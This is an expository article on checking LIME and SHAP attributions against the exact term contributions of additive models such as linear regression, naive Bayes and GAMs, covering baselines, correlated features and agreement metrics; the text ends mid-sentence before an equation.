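# Checking post-hoc feature attributions against a model's own built-in importance scores

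## Built-in scores and post-hoc attributions

Feature attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's prediction by giving a score to each feature, meaning each separate piece of the input, such as a patient's age or a word in a review. The score estimates how much that feature counted towards the output. Post-hoc attributions come from methods that are separate from the model and run after training, the best known being LIME and SHAP. Some models don't require these methods because their output is a sum with one term per feature, and those terms serve as built-in scores that anyone can read directly. Post-hoc methods work on any model, so researchers can also run them on these transparent models and check whether the estimated scores match the built-in ones.

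Researchers check attributions against built-in scores because attributions are otherwise hard to evaluate. People want attributions for black boxes, models such as deep neural networks whose workings are too complicated to follow, and nobody has the correct scores for a black box. Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2023), in *Can local explanation techniques explain linear additive models?*, describe a nearly circular problem, in which evaluating an attribution directly requires the true importance scores, but these are available only for models that people understand, and those models are not black boxes. Inspecting the attribution by eye does not solve this. If a heatmap over a photograph highlights the background instead of the animal, the heatmap may be wrong, or it may correctly show that a bad model relies on the background. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unifying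 VXAI* that a viewer cannot tell whether the method or the model is at fault. Different methods can also give conflicting scores for the same model and input.

### What the post-hoc methods compute

Three methods matter most here, and all three need only query access: they feed inputs to the model and observe the outputs.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, fits a simple linear model to the black box in the neighbourhood of one input. For a piece of text it makes thousands of copies with random words deleted and runs the black box on each. It then looks for the linear model $g$ that minimises

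$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\bigl(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\bigr).$$

Here $f$ is the black box, $x$ is the original input, $z$ is a perturbed copy, and $z'$ is a binary vector with a one for each word kept in the copy and a zero for each word removed. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as the distance $D$ between the copy and the original grows, so nearby copies have the most influence on the fit. The coefficients of $g$ are the attribution. The user chooses the distance function, the width $\sigma$ and the maximum number of features.

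SHAP divides up a gap. It starts from a baseline, usually a background sample of the data, and takes the model's average output there. The difference between that average and the actual prediction is what the features have to share. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, share it by Shapley values, a rule from cooperative game theory for splitting a joint payoff among players. Imagine revealing the features one at a time and noting how far the expected output moves at each step. The size of a step can depend on what came before it, so the rule averages over every possible order:

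$$\phi_i=\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[f_x(S\cup\{i\})-f_x(S)\bigr]$$

In this formula, $M$ is the number of features, $S$ runs over all sets of features that leave out feature $i$, and $f_x(S)$ is the expected output when only the features in $S$ are known.

With 20 features there are more than a million such sets, counting those that include feature $i$. KernelSHAP, the version that needs only model outputs, samples sets instead of listing them all. For each sampled set, it fills in the unknown features with values from the background data and runs the model. It then fits a weighted linear regression to the results, much as LIME does. Lundberg and Lee proved that the regression coefficients equal the Shapley values under one weighting, which favours sets that contain almost none or almost all of the features. Filling in features from background data treats them as independent,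 which they often are not in real data.

Local permutation importance is simpler. It replaces one feature's value in the input with the value from another row of the dataset and records the change in output, then repeats this for all the rows and averages the changes. The scores need not add up to the prediction, and Rahnama and colleagues included it to see whether a non-additive method could still describe an additive model. The sign is the reverse of the usual one, because replacing a feature that raised the prediction lowers the output. Their experiments compared only absolute values.

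### Models that carry their own scores

An additive model's output, on some scale, is a constant plus one term per feature or group of features. The simplest example is linear regression, where each feature has one coefficient that applies to every input. Leaving aside the choice of baseline, a feature's contribution to a prediction is its coefficient times its value, so a feature with a coefficient of 2 and a value of 3 adds 6 to the output.

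In logistic regression, the log-odds of a class, rather than its probability, are a constant plus a weighted sum of the features. The log-odds are the logarithm of the class's probability divided by the probability of its complement. A naive Bayes classifier assumes that the features are independent within each class, so its log-odds are also additive, with a term for each feature that reflects how much more likely the observed value is in one class than in the other. A generalized additive model, or GAM, replaces the straight line for each feature with a learned curve, and sometimes adds terms for pairs of features.

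The word "interpretable" can mislead here, because the check does not require a person to understand the model. Ribeiro and colleagues remark that users cannot be expected to understand a linear model with hundreds or thousands of active features, but such a model can still be used. *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2021) uses "white box" for any model from which a program can extract the exact contributions, whether or not a person could follow them. Its white boxes include sums of small neural networks, each of which takes only some of the features as input.

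### The check as a procedure

The review *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) lists the procedure as "White Box Check". Rahnama and colleagues' version is as follows.

1. Train an interpretable model on a dataset.
2. Take one input from the test set and read off the model's built-in scores for it. These become the reference scores.
3. Hand the post-hoc method the same model as a bare prediction function, with its coefficients hidden, and collect the attribution for the same input.
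4. Compare the two sets of scores with an agreement measure, such as a rank correlation.
5. Repeat for the other test inputs and average.

For the comparison in the third step to be fair, the post-hoc method must explain the same quantity that the reference scores add up to. For logistic regression and naive Bayes, Rahnama and colleagues therefore passed LIME and KernelSHAP the log-odds function instead of the probability, which both software packages allow. The method also must not use information about the model's form. They used KernelSHAP because SHAP's variant for linear models computes its answer directly from the coefficients.

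They describe the exercise as a sanity check. If a method cannot recover the terms of a weighted sum, there is good reason to distrust it on a deep network, but recovering them is easy, so success is only weak evidence that the method will work there.

### Three meanings of "ground truth"

Papers on attribution often report a comparison with "ground truth", a phrase that covers three different things. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) separate them into annotation checks, controlled data checks and white box checks in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*

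In an annotation check, people mark the parts of the input they consider relevant, and an attribution scores well if it picks out the same parts. This can penalise a faithful attribution, one that correctly describes what the model used. An experiment in the LIME paper, run for another purpose, provides an example. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other images, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal. An annotator asked to mark the evidence for "wolf" would presumably outline the animal, so a faithful attribution would highlight the snow and score poorly. Annotation checks therefore measure plausibility, which is how reasonable an attribution looks to people. Dembinsky and colleagues note that a trivial rule of highlighting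 the centre of the image can also do well on these checks.

In a controlled data check, the researcher builds the known answer into the dataset, so that a model that performs well ought to rely on certain features. In artificial pictures of flowers, for example, only the colour might distinguish the classes. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) extends one such method across binary images, tables and time series, and argues that the approach yields reliable reference explanations without human annotators.

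Knowing how the data were generated tells a researcher which features the model ought to use, but not which ones it does use, because the trained model is still a black box. If two columns carry the same information, a model can rely on either one and be equally accurate. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* requires a reasonable assumption that the model learned the intended reasoning, and recommends reporting the model's accuracy as support. High accuracy makes that assumption more likely but doesn't prove it.

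Rahnama and colleagues give a small example where the two kinds of reference differ even though the model has learned its task well. They generated a thousand points from the rule $Y = 2x_0 - x_1$ with some noise and trained a logistic regression that reached 98% test accuracy. The synthetic-data generator they used gave every point the same reference scores, $[1, -1]$, but the contributions inside the trained model varied from point to point because each depends on the feature's value.

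White box checks take the reference from the trained model itself, so they work even if the model learned something nobody intended. If a hospital's logistic regression relies on the patient ID number, the reference scores will include that number, and a faithful attribution should too. Only a transparent model's inner workings can serve as a description of that model, since annotations describe what people think about the task and a data recipe describes where the data came from. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) argues that when the reference comes unaltered from the explained model, a mismatch counts against the attribution and cannot be put down to the model having learned something else. However, the reference has to be worked out afresh for each class of model, and good results on simple models do not automatically carry over to black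 boxes. The built-in scores must also be faithful. Those of a weighted sum are faithful by construction, but a self-explaining network, a neural network designed to output scores along with its prediction, can produce scores that misrepresent how it works.

### From the 2016 test to a catalogue of metrics

This check dates back to the introduction of LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues tested their method on 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews, using 1,600 of each for training and 400 for testing. They trained two interpretable classifiers, a sparse logistic regression and a decision tree, to tell positive reviews from negative ones by their words. They limited both classifiers to at most ten features for any one review, which gave them a known set of truly important words for each prediction. Each post-hoc method then named up to ten words and was scored on recall, the fraction of the truly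 important words it found.

Ribeiro and colleagues compared LIME with three other methods. Parzen ranked words by the gradient of an approximation to the classifier, a greedy procedure repeatedly deleted the most influential word until the prediction changed, and the last method picked words at random. LIME's recall was above 90% for both classifiers on both sets of reviews. The greedy procedure roughly matched parzen on logistic regression but did much worse on decision trees, where changing one word at a time often doesn't change the output. Parzen's recall was low overall, which Ribeiro and colleagues attributed to the difficulty of approximating a classifier with so many possible words.

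This was good evidence that LIME finds the right words in a sparse text model, but it didn't test the scores LIME gives them. Recall doesn't depend on order, size or sign, so a method could list all ten words, get every weight wrong and still reach 100%. Wrong words in the list don't lower recall either, so if a prediction depended on only six words, a method could list those six plus four wrong ones and still reach 100%.

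A year later, Lundberg and Lee began their account of SHAP by writing that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". They made the point to explain why complex models, by contrast, need approximations. The white box check rests on the same premise, which later work applied to importance scores. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) took true importance scores from the log-odds of logistic regression and naive Bayes and compared attributions with them by Euclidean similarity, cosine similarity and rank correlation. Rahnama and colleagues extended the approach to 40 tabular datasets and added linear regression.

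The check is still uncommon. Dembinsky and colleagues sorted 362 publications on evaluating explanations into 41 groups of metrics. They list 12 references for the white box check and 119 for evaluation on datasets with a known answer, a group that includes both human annotations and synthetic data. The counts cover original proposals but not every later use, so they understate how often people run either kind of evaluation.

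The survey's online catalogue, hosted by the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), shows that reference models have included linear regressions, feature-additive models, decision trees, and small neural networks. The researchers set the parameters of these networks by hand, so they knew how each network would produce its output before running it. Agreement measures vary with the model. Studies with linear regressions tended to use mean squared error, while those whose model relied on only a few features could count hits and misses, as the LIME paper did.

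One study in the 2022 review used a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and treated the forest's own importance scores as the truth. Carmichael and Scheirer class such references as inexact because the scores are a proxy for what each feature added to a given prediction. They prefer exact contributions, which sum to the model's output and let a researcher check whether a method selected the right features and ranked them correctly.

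## What LIME and SHAP should return on an additive model

For an additive model, we can calculate by hand both the reference scores and the scores that an error-free run of LIME or SHAP would return. The two sets usually differ because each method measures a feature's effect against its own baseline and in its own units. A comparison that doesn't account for these differences will score even an error-free run poorly.

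### Reference scores

A linear regression with constant $b$ and weights $w_j$ outputs $f(x)=b+\sum_j w_jx_j$. The reference score for feature $j$ is its contribution, $w_jx_j$.

Logistic regression computes the same kind of sum, $s=b+\sum_j w_jx_j$, and converts it into a probability, $1/(1+e^{-s})$. The other class has probability $e^{-s}/(1+e^{-s})$. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the odds, $e^s$, whose logarithm is $s$, so the terms $w_jx_j$ are contributions to the log-odds.

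Gaussian naive Bayes fits a bell curve to each feature within each class and multiplies the resulting densities together. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$\log\frac{P(c\mid x)}{P(\neg c\mid x)}=\log\frac{P(c)}{P(\neg c)}+\sum_j\log\frac{N(x_j;\mu_{j,c},\sigma_{j,c})}{N(x_j;\mu_{j,\neg c},\sigma_{j,\neg c})}$$

Here $c$ is the class, $\neg c$ is its complement, and $N$ is the normal density with the mean and standard deviation of feature $j$ in that class. Rahnama and colleagues use each logarithm in the sum as the reference score for its feature. The score is positive when the feature's value is more typical of class $c$ than of $\neg c$. The formula is exact for two classes but not for three or more, because $\neg c$ is then a mixture of classes, and the density of a mixture does not split into one factor per feature.

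A GAM without interactions (terms that depend on several features jointly) outputs $f(x)=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)$. The reference score for feature $j$ is $f_j(x_j)$, the height of its curve at $x_j$. The other three models have this form on the right scale, so results about GAMs apply to them too.

### The exact SHAP values

Suppose the features are independent, so that the known values carry no information about the unknown ones. For an additive model, the expected output in the Shapley formula is then

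$$f_x(S)=\beta_0+\sum_{j\in S}f_j(x_j)+\sum_{j\notin S}E[f_j(X_j)].$$

Revealing feature $i$ replaces the average $E[f_i(X_i)]$ with the actual height $f_i(x_i)$ and leaves every other term alone. The step has the same size whichever features came earlier, so averaging over all the orders changes nothing:

$$\phi_i=f_i(x_i)-E[f_i(X_i)].$$

The exact SHAP value is therefore the reference score minus its average over the background data. For a linear model this is $w_i(x_i-E[X_i])$, which Lundberg and Lee state as a corollary. They give the base value, the expected output with no features known, as $b$, but it is $b$ plus the sum of the mean contributions. The two are equal only when the mean contributions sum to zero.

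KernelSHAP should recover these values. It fits $f_x(S)$ as a constant plus one number for each feature in $S$, which is exactly the form $f_x(S)$ has for an additive model. The fit leaves no residual, so a sample of the sets is enough, provided the sample is varied enough to tell the features apart and the software does not shrink or drop any coefficients. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, trained a GAM on a commuting dataset and used the default KernelSHAP software to compute SHAP values. They plotted one feature's values over the model's own curve for that feature. The points fell almost exactly on the curve, which had abrupt steps.

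By the same algebra, a feature's local permutation importance on an additive model is $E[f_i(X_i)]-f_i(x_i)$, which is its SHAP value with the sign reversed. An evaluation that compares absolute values should therefore score the two methods identically if they use the same background rows. If an experiment finds a gap between them, the cause is the choice of background data or something in the software, not the fact that only SHAP is an additive method.

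### A worked example

Take the linear model $f(x)=1+2x_1-3x_2+0.5x_3$ and the input $(1,2,3)$, with feature means of $(3,1,0)$ in the background data.

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 2 | −3 | 0.5 |
| Value in this input | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Contribution | 2 | −6 | 1.5 |
| Feature mean | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean contribution | 6 | −3 | 0 |
| Exact SHAP value | −4 | −3 | 1.5 |

The output is −1.5 and the average output is 4, so the SHAP values add up to −5.5. The model's own contributions add up to −2.5, because they are measured from the constant 1 instead of the average output.

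The two scores for $x_1$ even have opposite signs. Both are correct, but they use different baselines. The contribution is positive because a value of 1 gives a higher output than 0 would, and the SHAP value is negative because 1 gives a lower output than the typical value of 3.

Agreement measures count this difference as error. The features rank $x_2$, $x_1$, $x_3$ by absolute contribution and $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$ by absolute SHAP value. The Spearman correlation between these rankings is 0.5, or −0.5 if the features are ranked by signed values instead. The cosine similarity between the vectors of contributions and SHAP values is 0.36. A researcher who expected a perfect method to score 1 would conclude that SHAP had failed on a three-feature linear regression.

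Adding the mean contributions $(6,-3,0)$ back to the SHAP values $(-4,-3,1.5)$ recovers the exact contributions, $(2,-6,1.5)$. Carmichael and Scheirer make this correction in their experiments and estimate the means from the same background data they used for SHAP. Alternatively, SHAP can be run with a single row of zeros as its background, which makes the mean contributions all zero.

### The exact LIME coefficients

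LIME's software for tabular data sorts numerical features into bins by default. It also has an optional mode that treats them as numbers, and the two modes return different quantities.

In the numerical mode, LIME first standardises each feature by subtracting its mean $\mu_j$ and dividing by its standard deviation $\sigma_j$. In terms of the standardised values $z_j$, a linear model reads

$$f(x)=\Bigl(b+\sum_j w_j\mu_j\Bigr)+\sum_j (w_j\sigma_j)\,z_j.$$

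LIME fits a linear model to outputs that lie exactly on a plane, so the fit returns that plane however LIME weights the perturbed copies. (The fit also includes a small penalty on large coefficients, which has little effect with thousands of copies.) The attribution for feature $j$ is therefore $w_j\sigma_j$. Carmichael and Scheirer divide it by $\sigma_j$ and multiply by $x_j$ to get a contribution. Multiplying the attribution by $z_j$ instead gives $w_j(x_j-\mu_j)$, which is the SHAP value.

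This conversion works only for straight lines. If the model is a GAM, LIME fits a straight line to a piece of a curve, and the line's slope does not determine the curve's height, which is the feature's contribution. For the curve $x^2$ at $x=3$, a narrow neighbourhood gives a slope of about 6. Multiplying by the value gives about 18, but the contribution is 9, so the result is wrong by a factor of two even if LIME describes the curve near that point perfectly.

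The default mode took longer to analyse. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, derived its exact answer for a large number of perturbed copies. The software divides each feature into bins, by default four, with boundaries at the quartiles of the training data. To make a perturbed copy, it picks a bin at random for each feature and draws a value from within that bin. LIME then fits a linear model to ones and zeros, with a one wherever the copy's value fell in the same bin as the original input's. For a linear black box with $p$ bins per feature, the coefficient approaches

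$$\beta_j=w_j\Bigl(m_{j,\text{own}}-\frac{1}{p-1}\sum_{b\neq \text{own}}m_{j,b}\Bigr),$$

where $m_{j,b}$ is the average value that LIME draws from bin $b$ and "own" marks the bin that contains the input. In other words, LIME compares the input's bin with the average of the other bins. For a GAM, their general formula reduces to the same comparison with the average height of the curve in each bin in place of $w_jm_{j,b}$. A feature that the model does not use gets a score of zero, apart from sampling noise.

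The width of the neighbourhood does not appear in this formula, so in LIME's default mode it makes no difference to the answer on an additive model, even though LIME is known as a local method. Garreau and von Luxburg found that the width does matter for other models, where changing it can even reverse a coefficient's sign.

Binned LIME is close to a rounded version of SHAP. The bins hold equal shares of the data, so the average over the bins is roughly the feature's overall mean. Rearranging the formula then gives about $\frac{p}{p-1}w_j(m_{j,\text{own}}-E[X_j])$. With four bins, this is four thirds of the SHAP value of a typical member of the input's bin. The common factor doesn't affect a ranking or a cosine similarity, but the rounding can affect both. Binned LIME also has the same baseline mismatch as SHAP.

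Rounding also loses information that rescaling cannot restore. Two inputs that share all their bins get the same attribution, even though their contributions differ. Near the middle of a feature's range, the result can also depend on whether the number of bins is odd or even. Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrated this with ten features spread evenly between −10 and 10. With four bins, a value of 1 falls in the bin from 0 to 5, whose average is 2.5. The other three bins average about −0.83, so the coefficient is 3.33 times the model's weight. With five bins, the same value falls in the central bin, whose average is 0. The other four bins also average 0, so the coefficient is 0 however large the weight is. In their experiment, changing from four bins to five reduced all ten features' scores to nearly zero.

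### Conditions for an exact match

Even a method that makes no errors will match the reference scores only under certain conditions.

1. Both sets of scores must describe the same output scale, which for a logistic regression is the log-odds. Suppose a baseline input has log-odds of −3, and the three features of another input change this by +3, −4 and −8. The SHAP values for the log-odds are exactly those three numbers. For the probability they are about 0.15, −0.10 and −0.11, so the feature with the smallest effect on the log-odds gets the largest score.

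2. Both must use the same baseline. Standardising a feature sets its mean to zero, which removes the mismatch for that feature in a linear or logistic regression. Rahnama and colleagues standardised their numerical features but coded each category as a column of ones and zeros, and the mean of such a column is not zero. If the column has a weight of 2 and 30% of rows contain a one, then a row with a zero has a contribution of 0 and a SHAP value of −0.6.

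Standardising the features does not help with naive Bayes, because rescaling a feature leaves its likelihood ratio unchanged. Suppose a feature averages 2 in class $c$ and 0 in the other class, with a variance of 1 in both. Its reference score at value $x$ is $2(x-1)$. If 20% of the rows belong to class $c$, the average score is −1.2, which SHAP subtracts. A value of 0.6 then has a reference score of −0.8, which counts against class $c$, but a SHAP value of +0.4, which counts in its favour.

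3. Both must use the same feature units. In the worked example, suppose the standard deviations are 1, 1 and 8. LIME's numerical mode returns $(2,-3,4)$, which puts $x_3$ first although it has the smallest contribution, and the Spearman correlation on absolute values is −0.5. If all three standard deviations were 1, LIME would return $(2,-3,0.5)$ and score a perfect 1. LIME would be no more accurate in that case, since it recovers the weights exactly in both.

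4. The reference scores must be contributions and not coefficients. Carmichael and Scheirer criticise two studies from 2020 that graded LIME and SHAP against the coefficients of a linear regression. In the worked example, the exact SHAP values have a cosine similarity of only 0.09 with the coefficients. Rahnama and colleagues make a similar complaint about OpenXAI, a 2022 benchmark whose code uses the weights of a logistic regression as the correct answer for every input. In that benchmark, SmoothGrad, which averages the model's gradient over noisy copies of the input, agreed with the reference more closely than LIME and SHAP did. It could hardly have done otherwise, because the gradient of a weighted sum is the list of its weights.

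5. The curves of a GAM must be centred on the background data. Adding 5 to one curve and subtracting 5 from the constant leaves every prediction as it was but raises that feature's reference score by 5 for every input. The SHAP values stay the same. Subtracting each curve's average height removes the ambiguity. The average height is not the height at the average input: if a feature is −1 half the time and 1 the other half, the curve $x^2$ has an average height of 1 but a height of 0 at the mean. A researcher who saves time by giving SHAP a single row of feature means as its background has therefore changed the baseline.

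6. Both must follow the same convention for correlated features. Researchers disagree about which convention is right.

### Correlated features

When features are correlated, the "expected output given only the features in $S$" can mean two things. The marginal version fills in the unknown features from the background data, as KernelSHAP does, whether or not the combination is realistic. The conditional version averages only over cases that are consistent with the known values. In symbols, where $\bar S$ is the set of unknown features:

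$$v_{\text{marg}}(S)=E\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=E\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr].$$

Some papers call these interventional and observational. They are identical when the features are independent.

Bordt and von Luxburg proved that marginal Shapley values recover the centred terms of a GAM without interactions, however strongly the features depend on one another. They proved the same result for conditional Shapley values only when the features are independent, and showed by example that it can fail otherwise. The model in their example is $x_1+x_2$, where both features have mean 0 and variance 1 and their correlation is $\rho$. The marginal values are $x_1$ and $x_2$, which match the model's terms. The conditional value of the first feature is $(1+\rho/2)x_1-(\rho/2)x_2$, which depends on the second feature even though the two don't interact in the model.

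The effect is starker if the model outputs $x_1$ alone and ignores $x_2$, with the two features correlated as before. Given only $x_2$, the expected value of $x_1$ is $\rho x_2$. Revealing $x_2$ first therefore moves the expected output by $\rho x_2$, while revealing it second changes nothing because the output is already known. Averaging over the two orders gives $x_2$ a score of $\rho x_2/2$ and leaves $x_1-\rho x_2/2$ for $x_1$. With a correlation of 0.8 and the input $(1,2)$, the unused feature $x_2$ gets a score of 0.8 and $x_1$ gets 0.2, although their contributions to the output are 0 and 1.

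*The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) discusses the same problem with a linear model for predicting diabetes that does not use seven of its ten features. Shapley values that replace unknown features with fixed baseline values give all seven a score of zero, but conditional Shapley values may not. The paper explains that Shapley values always give zero to a feature that has no effect on the function $v$, but $v_{\text{cond}}$ depends on the data as well as the model, so a feature can affect $v_{\text{cond}}$ without affecting the model's output. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) concludes more generally that marginal Shapley values give zero to any feature the model does not depend on, while conditional ones may not.

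Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations and introduced independence as a simplifying assumption, so the marginal values that KernelSHAP computes would only approximate the intended conditional ones. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the marginal version is the correct one because dropping a feature should mean intervening on the model's input. In their view, the SHAP software was right despite its mistaken theoretical justification. They also object to later attempts to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional version more accurately. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) follows them in adopting the marginal definition and notes that TreeSHAP, the variant for tree models, implements it too.

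The choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values is still disputed. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) reports the argument that marginal values can give incorrect explanations when features are highly correlated, and points out that in the real world a change in one feature may cause a change in another. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard and leaves the marginal version aside.

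The impossible inputs that the marginal version creates, such as a toddler who is two metres tall, can make a black box behave erratically but are of little concern for an additive model. Each curve depends on one feature, so an unrealistic combination of ordinary values never takes any curve outside its usual range. The marginal convention is also the only consistent one for the white box check, because the reference scores describe the model's terms and do not reflect which features tend to occur together. A method that estimates conditional values will score lower on correlated data even if it computes them perfectly, because the reference scores measure something else. Testing how accurately it estimates conditional values requires a different reference.

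### Whether the decomposition is unique

The white box check is often attractive because an additive model seems to have one true set of scores, the terms it adds up. For a GAM without interactions, these terms are unique up to constants. If two sums of curves give the same output for every possible input, changing feature $j$ alone must change both sums by the same amount. The two curves for feature $j$ can therefore differ only by a constant, and centring the curves fixes the constants.

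Without centring, however, the constants can change the result of the check. The model in the worked example can also take the form

$$f(x)=4+2(x_1-3)-3(x_2-1)+0.5x_3.$$

Every prediction is the same as before, but the terms for the input $(1,2,3)$ are now $(-4,-3,1.5)$. These are the exact SHAP values, so SHAP's Spearman correlation rises from 0.5 to 1. A program adds up these terms if it subtracts the feature means before multiplying by the weights, and the earlier terms if it doesn't, so which terms "the model uses" depends on how someone wrote the software. Measuring temperature in kelvins instead of degrees Celsius would have a similar effect on uncentred contributions.

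Neither version is more correct than the other. Bordt and von Luxburg proved that every way of splitting a function into terms corresponds to some rule for handling unknown features, and that the Shapley values under that rule follow directly from the terms. The original contributions $(2,-6,1.5)$ correspond to setting unknown features to zero, and the centred ones to averaging over the background data. A model with interactions can be split in more ways, because parts of a joint term can move into the terms for single features and change their shape.

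Even without interactions, the reference scores may also not be unique if some combinations of inputs never occur. For example, if a model has one column for every category of a variable, exactly one of those columns is 1 in any valid row. Adding 1 to all of their weights and subtracting 1 from the constant doesn't change any valid prediction, but it raises the active category's reference score by 1.

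Rewriting the model this way doesn't alter the effect of changing a feature. In the worked example, raising $x_1$ from 1 to 3 raises the output by 4 in either form of the model. Comparing one feature's scores across many inputs, as Bordt and von Luxburg's plot does, is therefore a more reliable check than ranking the features of a single input. A wrong baseline shifts all of one feature's scores by the same amount, but it can change how the features rank against each other. Researchers who want to rank features need to choose a baseline first and apply it to both sets of scores.

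### The cost of exact answers

The average in the formula $f_i(x_i)-E[f_i(X_i)]$ can be hard to compute when the curve $f_i$ is complicated. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) analyzes how hard it is to compute exact Shapley values for several kinds of GAM, assuming independent features. For a model that outputs a number, the time needed grows only in proportion to the size of the model if the curves are splines, which are smooth curves made of polynomial pieces. The same holds for any type of curve if each feature can take only a fixed number of values.

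The problem becomes #P-complete if the curves are neural networks or ensembles of boosted trees and the inputs are continuous or can take very many discrete values. #P is a class of counting problems, and most computer scientists believe no fast algorithm solves all of them. Averaging such a curve exactly can amount to counting how many of its possible inputs give a certain result, and there may be exponentially many possible inputs.

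If the model returns only a class label, by testing whether the sum is above a threshold, computing exact Shapley values is #P-complete for every kind of GAM that Bassan and colleagues studied, including those with splines. The threshold makes the output non-additive, so the calculation no longer separates into one average per feature. The computation is easier when features have few possible values and the model's weights have limited precision.

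These results do not prevent the white box check. Explaining the log-odds is the easier case, where the output is a number. In practice, the baseline is also a finite list of background rows, and averaging a curve over a thousand rows takes a thousand evaluations, even if the curve is a neural network. A researcher can therefore compute the exact SHAP values for that baseline without running KernelSHAP, then compare them with KernelSHAP's output to separate estimation errors from differences in definition.

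## Measuring agreement with rank and cosine statistics

After putting the reference scores and the attribution on the same scale and baseline, a researcher has to summarize their agreement in a single number. Magnitude measures compare the sizes of the scores, while rank measures compare only their order, so the choice of measure can determine which attribution method scores best.

### Magnitude measures

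Let $r_1,\dots,r_M$ be the reference scores for the $M$ features of one input, and let $a_1,\dots,a_M$ be the post-hoc attribution. The Euclidean distance between them is

$$d(r,a)=\sqrt{\sum_j (r_j-a_j)^2}.$$

Euclidean distance depends on the scale and sign of every feature's attribution, and is zero only when the two vectors match exactly. It is in the units of the model's output, so a distance of 0.3 is trivial for a model that predicts house prices in dollars but may be large for one that outputs log-odds. Dividing by the length of the reference vector, $\sqrt{\sum_j r_j^2}$, gives a relative error that is comparable across models.

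Rahnama and colleagues instead turn the distance into a similarity, $1/(\varepsilon+d)$, where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. This similarity has almost no upper limit. A distance of 0.001 gives a similarity of 1,000, so one near-perfect match can outweigh hundreds of ordinary ones in an average.

Cosine similarity measures the angle between the two lists:

$$\cos(r,a)=\frac{\sum_j r_ja_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j r_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2}}.$$

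Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1 and is unaffected by overall scale, so doubling every score in an attribution leaves it unchanged. It depends on the signs of the scores, and the largest scores dominate it. Pearson correlation is the same calculation after subtracting each list's mean.

### Rank measures

Spearman correlation replaces each score with its rank. If feature $j$ has rank $R_j$ in the reference and $Q_j$ in the attribution, and there are no ties, then

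$$\rho_s=1-\frac{6\sum_j (R_j-Q_j)^2}{M(M^2-1)}.$$

Spearman's rank correlation equals the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Tied features usually share the average of the ranks they occupy. The short formula based on squared rank differences is then no longer exact, but the Pearson calculation still works.

Kendall's tau looks at pairs of features. Let $C$ be the number of pairs that both lists put in the same order and $D$ the number that they put in opposite orders. With $n_0=M(M-1)/2$ pairs in total,

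$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n_0},\qquad \tau_b=\frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(n_0-t_r)(n_0-t_a)}}.$$

The second version corrects for ties, with $t_r$ and $t_a$ counting the tied pairs in each list.

Kendall's tau and Spearman's correlation ignore magnitude, so changing an attribution from (3, 2, 1) to (1000, 2, 1) affects neither. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes Kendall's tau as more sensitive to local rank inversions. This holds with ten features, where swapping two neighbours in an otherwise perfect ranking lowers Kendall's tau by 0.044 and Spearman's correlation by 0.012. Spearman's correlation falls further when a feature moves a long way. If the least important of the ten features jumps to first place, Spearman's correlation falls to 0.45 and Kendall's tau only to 0.60.

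### Measures for the top of the list

People who use attributions rarely read the whole ranking. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, who typically looked at the top five to ten features. Of the 25, 21 considered two attributions to disagree if their top features differed, 19 if the signs differed and 18 if the top features were in a different order. All but one thought that raw values from different methods were not directly comparable. This objection matters less in a white box check, where a researcher can often convert the values to contributions first.

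Krishna and colleagues derived four top-k measures from the interviews, and the OpenXAI benchmark also uses them. Let $T_k(r)$ and $T_k(a)$ be the sets of $k$ features with the largest absolute scores in each list, and let $B$ be the set of features in both.

- Feature agreement is $|B|/k$. It ignores order and sign.
- Rank agreement is the number of features in $B$ with $R_j=Q_j$, divided by $k$. It ignores sign.
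- Sign agreement is the number of features in $B$ whose scores have the same sign in both lists, divided by $k$. It ignores order.
- Signed-rank agreement counts only features in $B$ that match on both rank and sign, again divided by $k$.

All four measures use the sizes of the scores only to rank features, and they ignore everything below the cut-off. A feature that drops from fifth place to sixth counts as a complete miss at $k=5$. OpenXAI avoids picking one cut-off by computing each measure for every $k$ and taking the area under the curve.

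Krishna and colleagues also define pairwise rank agreement, the share of feature pairs that appear in the same order in both lists. Without ties, this share equals $(\tau+1)/2$, so it adds no information beyond Kendall's tau.

Rank-biased overlap, which information-retrieval researchers introduced in 2010, covers the whole ranking but gives the top more weight. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, use a version for complete rankings:

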